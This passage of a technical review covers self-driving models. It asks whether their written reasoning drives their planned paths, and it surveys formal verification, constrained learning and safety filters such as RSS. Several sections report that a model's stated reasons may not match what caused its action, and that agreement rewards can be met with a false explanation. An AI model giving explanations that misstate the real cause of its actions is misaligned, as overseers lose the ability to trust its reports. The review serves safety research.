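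Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether this happens in four driving models. They changed a model's written reasoning, kept the images the same, and measured how far the planned path moved. Because any change of wording can move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

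effect = d(edited, original) − d(paraphrased, original)

Here d is the average distance between two paths. For comparison, blanking the cameras moved the path by between 2.4 and 3.3 metres.

| Model | Effect of deleting the reasoning | Effect of rewriting the decision | Stated left or right matches the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| ORION | 7% | About 0% | Too few scenes |
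| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

(The effects are percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras. ORION's come from a different set of scenes.)

The text AutoVLA generated predicted its direction well but had little influence on it, probably because the text and the path both depend on the same images and route instruction. Such text can help a passenger predict the next manoeuvre, but it is poor evidence of what caused that manoeuvre.

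Alpamayo-1.5 shows almost the opposite pattern. Rewriting its decision moved the end of its path about 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, a substantial fraction of a lane's width. The paper calls the connection weak, but blanking the cameras is such an extreme change that an effect 19% as large may still matter. Yet the model's statements about left and right matched its path slightly less often than chance. The test judged direction by which side the path ended on, so a small move to the left on a right-hand bend could count as a mismatch. This may explain some of the 84 mismatches, but a model whose words reliably described its path should still have done better.

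Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images. The models stopped mentioning the removed objects, which suggests that their words depend on the camera images. But the new path did not always match the new words. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated manoeuvre from moving right to moving left while its path stayed nearly the same.

Other tests give similar results. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without various inputs. Leaving out the written reasoning barely changed planning scores, but leaving out the car's own motion and navigation data lowered them sharply. A model trained without either images or reasoning planned at least as well as the full version. This result is disturbing, but it may reflect the benchmark as much as the models, because a car's recent movement is often enough to predict its next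 few seconds.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models questions about cause and effect in traffic, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the models' paths, with a correlation of −0.1. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Answering such questions is also different from explaining a model's own action. In a more direct test, replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions did not change its path. That test covered a single scene, so the average effects that Manalu and colleagues measured are better evidence.

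### Rewarding words that match the path

Reinforcement learning can train a model to make its words and actions agree. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a training stage with separate rewards for the quality of the reasoning, the quality of the path and the agreement between them. To measure agreement, a program translates the path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and compares them with the decision stated in the text. The agreement reward is 1 if they match in both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the reasoning alone made agreement worse.

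*WorkDrive* (2026) uses a similar reward for driving through roadworks. It compares the stated manoeuvre with the average curvature of the path.

These rewards measure whether the car does what the text describes, not whether it does so for the stated reason. If a model brakes because of a shadow but writes that it is braking for a pedestrian, the agreement reward is still 1 because the car brakes. Nvidia's reward for reasoning quality might penalize the false explanation, since another language model compares the text with a reference explanation. But if there really is a pedestrian beside the shadow, the model can get the maximum for both rewards even if the pedestrian had no effect on its braking.

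The evidence that such training works is limited. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, but the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested was not, although Nvidia's paper describes a reinforcement stage for Alpamayo-R1. If they are right about the tested version, the training may have made the path more sensitive to the words, but it did not make the stated direction more accurate. One possible reason is that the language model learns to write paths as a series of symbols during training, while a separate network generates the path the car follows. Agreement between the words and the first path may not carry over to the second.

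Song and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did not restore the connection between reasoning and planning. However, their rewards covered only the accuracy of the path and the format of the answer, not whether the reasoning agreed with the planned path, so the result is weak evidence about what a better reward could achieve.

Shi and colleagues switched off CLEAR's text output during reinforcement learning. Switching it back on would not explain what CLEAR learned in that stage, because the text comes from the frozen language model, not from the network that corrects the plan. If the plan learned by imitation is to continue but the correction makes the car brake, the text can at best explain why the model planned to continue.

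### Does readability make driving worse?

Most of the comparisons here do not support engineers' frequent assumption that a readable controller must drive less well than an unrestricted one. The added training term in Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's controller raised its driving score, and the decision trees matched larger networks. Alpamayo-R1 improved on versions of the model that output only a path, in both ordinary and difficult scenes. In WorkDrive, the collision rate was 11.5% for a version that output both its manoeuvre and its reasoning, and 12.3% for one that output only its reasoning.

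But most of these designs do not force the controller to act on the readable part. A decoded map or a written reason can add useful training signals, but the policy can still use everything else in the image. This probably explains why such outputs reduce driving performance so little and why they reveal so little about the decision. The trees do act only on readable inputs, but a simulator supplied those inputs directly, so they did not have to be extracted from camera images.

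A model that writes a sentence before each plan needs extra computing time, which matters in an emergency. Training a model to drive can also reduce its ability to explain. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general-purpose models they were built on, and found that accuracy on causal questions fell by between 2 and 34 percentage points, with the largest drop in Alpamayo-1.5.

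Two of those four models started from the same general-purpose model, and their results seem to show a trade-off between explaining and driving. OpenREAD answered 64% of the causal questions correctly, compared with 55% for UniDrive-VLA, but its paths were on average 3.97 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.68 metres for UniDrive-VLA. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference in question accuracy to the rewards used in training. That is a reasonable guess, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, which also differ in other ways, so it does not measure how much making a model readable worsens its driving.

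Properly measuring how much driving performance is lost by limiting a camera-based policy to a readable list would require training the same policy twice by reinforcement learning, once with access to all image features and once with only the list, and comparing the two in closed loop. The loss would probably be small on a clear motorway and larger where the evidence is hard to name, such as a hidden car's headlights reflecting off a wall.

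## What can be proved about a controller that sees through a camera

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. It can cover infinitely many situations, including ones nobody thought to test, whereas a test drive or an edited image covers only one. Researchers have proved such properties for a few small camera-based controllers doing simple tasks. All of these proofs assume something about which images the camera can produce, and that assumption is very hard to check for a real camera.

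To prove anything about a driving controller, engineers need a precise property to prove, such as that the car stops before it reaches an obstacle. They also need equations for the car's movement, the trained network, and a description of the images the camera can produce in each situation. For simple manoeuvres, all of these are fairly easy to get except the description of the images. Whether the network was trained by imitation or reinforcement learning makes little difference, because the proof concerns the finished weights.

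### Following many drives at once

Each control step goes from state to image to action to next state:

oₜ = h(sₜ, e)

aₜ = π(oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The state sₜ might be the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The camera h turns the state and the surrounding conditions e, such as the light, into an image oₜ. The policy π turns the image into an action aₜ, and the car's equations f give the next state.

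A simulation follows one starting state through this loop, while a proof follows a whole set of them. If R₀ is the set of allowed starting states and E the set of allowed conditions, the states that the car can reach one step later are

Rₜ₊₁ = { f(s, π(h(s, e))) : s in Rₜ, e in E }

If none of these reachable sets contains a collision, no drive from those starting states under those conditions can crash in the period covered.

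Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so programs enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. The constants in the following example come from an emergency-braking problem in Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. With a braking command u between 0 and 1, the car slows down at 2.53 + 5.40u metres per second squared, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds. Suppose the car is 20 to 20.6 metres from a stationary obstacle, its speed is 10 to 10.3 metres per second, and the network's command is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One step later,

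distance: from 20 − 10.3 × 0.05 = 19.49 to 20.6 − 10 × 0.05 = 20.10 metres

speed: from 10 − 5.77 × 0.05 = 9.71 to 10.3 − 4.69 × 0.05 = 10.07 metres per second

The new box is slightly bigger than the old one and contains some impossible combinations of distance and speed. For example, the shortest distance requires a starting speed of 10.3 metres per second, but the lowest speed requires a starting speed of 10. Extra states don't invalidate a proof, because if the enlarged set avoids a collision, so does the real one. But they accumulate, and after enough steps the box may touch the obstacle even if no real drive would. The result is then "unknown", which means either that the car is unsafe or that the boxes are too loose.

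The program also has to work out the range of commands, 0.4 to 0.6 in this example, from the network. Many networks are made of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A unit whose input always lies between 2 and 5 simply passes it on, but if the input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the program has to treat positive and negative inputs separately or use looser bounds that cover both. A hundred such units give up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so the difficulty can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

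### Why pixels are a bad place to define safety

Checking every possible image is infeasible. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 values. Each value can take 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits.

Verification programs can instead cover all the images close to a given one. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, define this property, called local robustness, for an image x and a change x̃:

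if no pixel changes by as much as δ, then |π(x + x̃) − π(x)| < ε

A robustness proof can show that small changes to an image cause only small changes in steering. For instance, it might show that the steering changes by less than one degree if no pixel changes by more than 1% of the brightness range. This is useful for assessing the effect of sensor noise, but it gives little assurance about collisions. If the network misses a cyclist in the original image, the proof only confirms that it also misses the cyclist in every nearly identical image. A network that drives straight on whatever the image shows would also satisfy the property. The property covers a single moment, so it doesn't limit how far many small steering errors can take the car. Nor does the proof cover a shadow across the road, which changes many pixels by much more than the allowed amount although the right action stays the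 same.

According to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), many verification methods treat networks in isolation, and few studies of complete control loops handle camera images directly.

A more useful property would be that the car brakes whenever there is a pedestrian in its path, but "there is a pedestrian" has no definition in terms of pixels. A pedestrian may be a child in a yellow raincoat, a pair of legs below a van door or a few grey pixels at dusk. A formula that sorted all images correctly would be a perfect pedestrian detector, which engineers would use in the car. Using another trained network as the definition would make the proof depend on that network's mistakes. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes the same obstacle for the apparently simple requirement that a network should recognise every image of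 a car five metres ahead, because such images vary with the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

Lidar readings are easier to model than camera images. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, studied a robot that uses lidar to move among obstacles with straight edges and known positions. Each laser beam measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in its direction, so geometry gives an exact formula for the readings at every position. No such formula exists for a camera image, which also depends on colours, textures and light.

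### A network that generates runway images

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the missing formula with a trained network. Their controller had to keep a small aircraft on a runway as it taxied at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. A camera on the wing took a picture, software reduced it to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and an image network estimated the aircraft's sideways position p and heading error θ. A fixed rule then set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The image network was trained on labelled pictures rather than by reinforcement learning.

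Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 simulated pictures, using a generative adversarial network. One network generates images, a second learns to distinguish them from the training pictures, and the first learns to produce images that the second misclassifies. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Their verification program could not handle this generator, so they trained a simpler network to reproduce its images.

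Next, the researchers joined the generator to the controller. The combined network takes position, heading and the two extra numbers as inputs and outputs a steering angle. It still produces an image as an intermediate step, but the program only has to consider ranges of four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, then used those angles to find the cells the aircraft could reach next.

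They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways starting position on it, provided that the starting angle is reasonably small. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. It then stays there indefinitely, because the set of reachable cells stops changing. A few starting states near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, remained unproved, probably because it has no room to turn.

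All of this holds only for images that the generator can produce. To check how well these cover the real ones, Katz and colleagues took each training image oᵢ, with its known state sᵢ, and computed its distance from the closest image that the generator G can produce for that state:

dᵢ = min over z of ‖G(z, sᵢ) − oᵢ‖

z stands for the two extra numbers, and a distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white. The recall measure is the share of training images whose distance is below a chosen limit. It revealed that an alternative generator produced almost only views between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that generator would have been mathematically valid but would have left out most views containing a dash.

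High recall is necessary, but it is fairly weak evidence that the generator covers everything the camera will record. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, so recall can't detect whether the generator misses conditions that those images also lack. Two images with similar pixel values can also lead to different steering.

### Driving the same network off the taxiway

The image network in this proof came from earlier work by Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer. In 400 ordinary simulations under four kinds of cloud cover, it brought the aircraft to within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds. The researchers then tried to make the network fail using adaptive stress testing, in which a search algorithm learns to cause failures by controlling the environment.

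At each step, the algorithm chose how strongly to disturb the image. A verification program then calculated the pixel changes of that strength that would turn the rudder furthest in one direction. This reduced the search from 128 pixel values per step to one number. The algorithm earned a reward for each disturbance according to its assumed probability p(a), with small disturbances counted as more likely:

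reward = log p(a) for each step before the end

reward = −α − β × (distance from failure) if the run ends without a failure

The penalty in the second line is very large, so the algorithm first learns to cause a failure and then looks for the most likely way of doing so.

When each pixel could change by at most 2.7% of the brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8%, it found changes that steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At 3.5%, pushing the aircraft constantly in one direction wasn't enough to make it leave the taxiway, but the search found changes that did so by turning it right and then sharply left. Random changes of the same size never moved the aircraft more than five metres from the centreline, even though the researchers used the most effective of 5,000 at every step. Testing with random noise alone would have made the controller look much safer than it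 was.

The failures also had an understandable cause. The disturbances darkened the lines at the edges of the taxiway, and they worked best when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes. When Julian and colleagues started the same sequence of disturbances elsewhere, so that the aircraft crossed at a dash, it stayed on the taxiway.

This result doesn't contradict the later proof, because the generator doesn't produce the disturbed images. Katz and colleagues list combining generated variation with pixel noise as future work. How much the failures matter depends on what can happen to the camera. Random dirt is very unlikely to form the worst possible pattern for 26 steps in a row, but an attacker might create one. Worn paint could also make the edge lines hard to detect.

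Searching and proving fail in opposite ways. One crash found by a search is enough to show that the controller is unsafe in that simulator, whereas a search that finds nothing proves nothing. A successful proof rules out every failure within its assumptions, but an unsuccessful one leaves engineers not knowing whether there is a real danger. A search also needs only a simulator it can run, with no mathematical description of the images, so engineers can use it on much larger systems. (Julian's version does depend on a verification program for each image, which limits the size of the network.)

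### Braking for a stopped car

Cai, Fan and Bak extended the generator method to a driving task in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, in grey or colour. One network estimates the distance from the image, and a second uses that estimate and the car's true speed to choose a braking command. The second network learned by reinforcement learning, but the first was trained separately, so the controller is closer to a very small modular system than to an end-to-end one.

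The researchers divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Analysing one step at a time proved none of the cells safe, not even those where the car is far away and almost stationary, because the program rounds the car's movement to whole cells. Each cell is 0.6 metres long. At 20 decisions per second, a car moving at 0.2 metres per second covers only one centimetre per step, but if it might touch the next cell, the program marks that whole cell as reachable. After a hundred steps, it has marked all 60 metres, and the analysis can't rule out a crash.

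Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several control steps into one large network and rounding to cells only at the end. They proved 384 cells safe with two steps joined and 2,669 with three. Simulations had found crashes from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Joining more than three steps made the network too large to analyse in practice.

They could prove more when the controller made decisions less often. The share of undecided cells fell to 7.4% when it made 10 decisions per second instead of 20, and to 3.5% when it made 5. Simulated crashes became slightly more common because the car reacted later, with 1.7% more unsafe cells at 10 decisions per second and 4.4% more at 5. The share of undecided cells therefore depends more on the limits of the method than on how well the car drives.

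ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same pattern in the taxiing aircraft. The proportion of cells they could prove safe fell from 90% with one decision per second to 76% with ten and to zero with a hundred. They then replaced the network with simple linear formulas plus an error margin, which allows the steering to change continuously. With this method, 83% to 84% of cells came out as safe, provided the margins are large enough, but the available programs could not determine whether they are for around 80% of the cells. The result is promising but will not be proved until someone completes those checks.

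### Guarantees for most starting positions

A proof for every starting state can be too expensive, so Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, cover only a random sample of them. For each sampled state, a program tries to prove that the car stays in its lane for a fixed number of steps, whatever images the generator produces. If it succeeds for V out of N states, then with confidence 1 − δ,

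P(safe) ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

P(safe) is the probability that a new starting state is safe. The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it accounts for the worst case over images but gives only a probability over starting states.

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. At 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 0.03, so the guaranteed probability can't exceed 97% even if every proof succeeds. A formula designed for the case where every proof succeeds would raise that limit to about 99.85%. Both figures are far too low for a car that starts thousands of trips, and raising them much further would take a far larger sample, as with mileage tests.

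The calculation also assumes that the sampled starting states are typical of real use, and that the generator can produce an image within a small distance ε of every real image. Researchers can test the second assumption on collected images, but they can't prove it for images that nobody has taken. The images in the experiments were again only 8 by 16 pixels, in greyscale.

The training method may be the more practical contribution. Ma and colleagues started with a controller that imitated a conventional steering program, then adjusted its weights to keep the provable range of sideways positions narrow. They tested it in the flight simulator, in CARLA and on a one-tenth-scale car in a model city. They report that it had higher guaranteed probabilities than three earlier methods for safe control and drove about as well as controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A developer who needs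 a proof should probably train the network with the proof in mind.

Purely statistical methods can handle larger networks but give weaker guarantees. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) points out that conformal prediction, a popular method of this kind, assumes that training and test data come from equivalent distributions. Driving in closed loop often violates this assumption.

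### The newest results

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) verifies networks that go directly from image to action, all trained by reinforcement learning. The images are greyscale and 96 by 96 pixels. One of the four tasks is braking behind a stopped car in CARLA, from 6 to 8 metres away at about 6 metres per second.

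Removing the generator's extra numbers, so that each state always produces the same image, made the bounds on the controller's performance 1.9 to 69 times narrower. However, the proof then doesn't cover any change in lighting or weather. Even with the narrower bounds, the program left 55.55% of the starting states for the braking task undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. More computing time would presumably settle some of these. Across the four tasks, the image part of the loop caused an average of 67% to 78% of the looseness in the bounds, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

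In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett classified all 10,000 cells in the grey version of Cai and colleagues' braking problem, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes from the other 3,464. Much of the improvement came from working backwards from the collision to the states that could lead to it. The analysis took 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time, or about a day and a half on 30 processors. Engineers would have to repeat it after every retraining, but that is far quicker than repeating hundreds of millions of test miles.

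The colour version uses a new image generator, trained with one extra input that has a physical meaning, the height of the sun from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof therefore covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name, which is an improvement on inputs with no physical meaning. The analysis proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes from 3,498. Of the other 1,825 cells, all but three had not yet been analysed.

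These totals overstate how much depends on the network, whose decisions determine the outcome in only about three tenths of the cells. By the car's equations, full braking from 30 metres per second takes about 57 metres, so in nearly a third of the grid no controller could prevent a crash. The car also slows considerably without braking, so in more than a third of the grid it would stop in time even if the network never braked.

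The colour result also required a simpler image network than the original problem's, which has 1.73 million weights and uses attention layers that are harder to analyse. Within about ten hours of processor time, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with the original. But the original estimated distances more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres instead of 0.38. As with the slower controllers of Cai and colleagues, the version that is easier to prove safe may drive worse.

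The table shows what the main guarantees cover. (For Cai and colleagues, it gives the version with colour images, attention layers and ten decisions per second.)

| Study | Images | Variation at a given state | Time covered | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Runway, 8 × 16, grey | Two numbers without a set meaning | Unlimited | 32 hidden units | Stays on the runway from most starting states |
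| Cai and colleagues | Stopped car, 32 × 32, colour | Four numbers without a set meaning | Until the car stops | About 1.85 million weights | 57% of cells proved safe |
| Ma and colleagues | Lane or runway, 8 × 16, grey | Ten numbers without a set meaning | A fixed number of steps | Size not given | At most 97% of starting states guaranteed safe |
| Geng and colleagues | Stopped car, 96 × 96, grey | None | 2 seconds | About 37,000 weights | 44% of starting states settled |
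| Akinwande and colleagues | Stopped car, 32 × 32, colour | Height of the sun | 11.9 seconds | About 220,000 weights | 47% of cells proved safe, 35% unsafe |

Every row of the table concerns generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on pictures from CARLA and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces. Engineers always prove things about models. A bridge calculation, for example, assumes a certain strength of steel, which engineers can measure. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a generator covers everything that a camera on a public road might record.

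### From one stopped car to a city street

The largest controller in the table has about 1.85 million weights and receives 3,072 colour values per image. The city-driving controller of Toromanoff and colleagues, which is small by current standards, has about 16 times as many weights and 324 times as many input values. CLEAR has about a billion weights. Faster programs and processors may well narrow this gap.

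The number of things that can vary on a street is a bigger obstacle. The braking problem has two state variables, and dividing each into 100 parts gives 10,000 cells. Ten other road users, each with two coordinates, a speed and a heading, would add 40 variables and multiply the number of cells by 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰. Cleverer methods don't need to examine every cell, but Cai and colleagues warn that verification time could grow exponentially beyond two variables.

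A proof for city driving would also need a generator that can produce any street, in any weather, from any position the car might reach, and a description of how other people may behave. If that description allows a pedestrian to step out at any moment, almost no driving at normal speed is provably safe. Ruling this out would exclude the most important case from the proof.

No published result comes close to proving that a large camera-based driving network is safe. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* calls it intractable to verify planners with millions of neurons directly. It proposes using the large network to generate a path and proving properties only of a small controller that keeps the vehicle close to that path. This is much more feasible because the controller works with positions and speeds instead of images, but the proof still depends on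 the car locating obstacles correctly.

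## Constraints and safety filters around the learned policy

Nobody can yet prove that a large driving network is safe, so engineers often try to limit what it can do. They can build the limit into training, so that the policy learns to avoid unsafe behaviour. They can also add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action or path and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) suggest in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that such a filter could keep a car safe even if engineers have not fully validated the rest of its software. If so, a simple filter could make it acceptable to use a policy that engineers cannot interpret.

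### A limit on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the reward for progress and comfort from a cost for dangerous events, such as 1 for every collision. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

J(π) is the expected return, C(π) is the expected total cost of a drive, and b is the limit the designer sets on that cost. The designer states how many crashes are acceptable instead of having to decide how much progress is worth a crash.

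The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ × (C(π) − b)

Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 drives, so b = 0.01, and the current policy has five. The excess is 0.04, so with a step size of 10, the algorithm raises λ by 0.4 at each update until collisions become rarer. If the collision rate falls below the limit, the algorithm lowers λ.

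A policy that crashes on one drive in 100 meets this limit exactly, even if all the crashes involve cyclists at the same junction, because the limit applies only to the average. Setting b to zero would rule out crashes in theory, but when crashes are rare, C is as hard to estimate as the effect of a large crash penalty.

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several such methods in MetaDrive, a simulator that builds random road layouts. The policies received 49 numbers, 30 of them lidar distances, and no camera images. They trained on 20 maps and were tested on 20 others. Each collision or departure from the lane counted as one safety violation.

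| Method | Drives that reached the destination | Average cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, with a Lagrange multiplier | 27% | 1.57 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 91% | 1.31 |

The multiplier cut PPO's cost by 83%, but the car reached its destination less often. Hu and colleagues added a second constraint, for which a trained network judges whether the next five steps are safe by rules on speed, heading and time to collision. Their method had the best averages on both measures, although its cost varied by about 1 between groups of tests, so its lead over TRPO is uncertain. Even this policy hit something or left its lane more than once per drive on average. (Drives evidently continued after a collision, or PPO could not have averaged 15.)

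In roundabouts and at junctions, the new method had a slightly higher cost than one of the competing methods. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to other vehicles running into the car while it waited to give way.

### Learned goals and a fixed planner

Because an average can't protect any particular pedestrian, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the safety rules outside learning altogether. Their 2016 design divides the policy into two functions:

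path = T(D(s))

D is a set of neural networks trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Given the situation s, it chooses a target speed, a sideways position, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. T, a planner that training does not change, turns these goals into penalties and searches for the path over the next second with the lowest penalty. Under "give way", for example, a path incurs no penalty if the car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle.

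The planner considers only paths that obey hard constraints. The car must stay on the road and keep away from where other vehicles are predicted to be at about the same time. If the networks output a reckless goal, the planner searches for the path that comes closest to it within the constraints.

The researchers demonstrated the design on a double merge, where vehicles join from both sides and many have to cross to the other side. The networks first decide whether to change lane, then whether to go at once or push towards the lane marking to claim a gap, then whether to speed up, and finally how to treat each vehicle. An engineer can read this sequence to find the decision that led to a bad manoeuvre, but not the reason for it.

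Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that this design always ensures functional safety. That claim is too strong, because the constraints rely on predictions of where other vehicles will go, and drivers may not behave as predicted. The system received the position, speed and heading of every car within 100 metres, so the test did not require finding those cars in an image. The researchers call the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software.

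### Shields that look ahead

A filter that intervenes only when a crash is imminent may act too late to prevent it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues address this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) by computing in advance which actions are safe in which states. An engineer writes rules such as "the car never runs a red light" in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The resulting shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. Both versions restrict the policy only when an action could lead to a violation.

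The computation treats driving as a game against the environment. A state counts as safe only if the car can keep every rule from then on, whatever the environment does. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At ten decisions per second, it travels another 2 metres if it waits one more step before braking. The shield therefore has to make it brake once it is less than 42 metres from the edge.

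This guarantee holds for any policy, including an untrained network that acts at random. But it requires a simplified model that includes everything the real environment might do. Such a model is easy to build for a cliff but harder for a street, where a pedestrian might step out at any moment. Proofs for city driving have the same problem.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids this problem by fixing what a driver may reasonably assume about other people. Mobileye researchers introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It turns common-sense rules, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited, into formulas. The rule against hitting someone from behind gives a minimum following distance:

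d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and afterward it brakes at b_min or harder. The hardest braking assumed for the front car is b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

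Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), the response time is half a second and a is 0.3g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The car behind can brake at 0.6g and the car in front at 1g. Then

d = 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres

When the gap to the car in front falls below the safe distance, the car must respond within half a second and then brake at 0.6g or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The Mobileye researchers prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front if the assumptions hold. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest. A situation counts as dangerous only if the gap is too short both lengthwise and sideways, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains.

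*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how to put such a rule around an unverified controller. The controller drives while the distance is safe. If the distance becomes unsafe, a simple verified response takes over and returns control once the distance exceeds the safe minimum by some margin.

Anyone can check the formula by hand, which is a big advantage over a network with a billion weights. But its result varies greatly with its inputs. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, mostly using figures from Koopman and colleagues.

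| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5 metres |
| The car in front is travelling at 20 metres per second, not 25 | 52.0 metres |
| The car in front stops dead, for example by hitting a boulder | 72.4 metres |
| The car behind can brake at only 0.3g | 100.1 metres |
| The car behind is on ice and can brake at only 0.05g | 695.3 metres |

The second row is the most worrying for a camera-based system. If the car overestimates the speed of the vehicle ahead by 5 metres per second, it accepts a gap 11.5 metres too short, even though the calculation is correct.

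Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision partway through braking when the car behind has the better brakes. They added a term for that case. To avoid keeping an icy-road distance in summer, they suggest a separate set of values for each kind of condition. The proof then holds within each set, but it remains uncertain whether the car will choose the right set, since it could mistake ice for wet asphalt.

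RSS also defines which collisions a car is responsible for, so a car that follows it perfectly could still kill someone. For example, when a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, RSS allows an approaching car with a green light to drive on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. This is a reasonable standard, since a driver who planned for every such case would have to drive very slowly through town.

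### Choosing a different path or action

Some recent filters work directly with end-to-end planners. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) modifies DiffusionDrive, a planner that uses cameras and lidar and learned from human driving. It defines a catastrophic failure as a plan that scores zero on NAVSIM, usually because the car hits someone, leaves the road or goes in the wrong direction. As the car drives, the filter creates variants of the planner's preferred path by changing its heading or speed by 5% or shifting it sideways by less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all the paths for safety using a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest.

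Catastrophic failures fell 48%, from 653 to 340 in 12,146 scenes. Part of this improvement may come from training, because Sural and Rajkumar also retrained the planner with penalties for leaving the road and getting too close to others, and they did not test the two changes separately. About one in 36 four-second plans still failed catastrophically.

With the filter, cases of leaving the road fell from 448 to 154, but the collision score hardly changed, from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100. A likely reason is that the map shows the edge of the road even if the network has misread it, provided the car knows its position accurately, while the positions of other road users come from the planner's own network. If that network misses a pedestrian, the filter cannot reject a path for hitting that pedestrian.

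Xiaomi EV also compares alternatives while driving, but for DriveRL, the teacher that receives exact positions, and not for the camera student. The program takes the policy's preferred action and up to 63 others sampled from the same policy, and simulates five steps after each. It scores an action by

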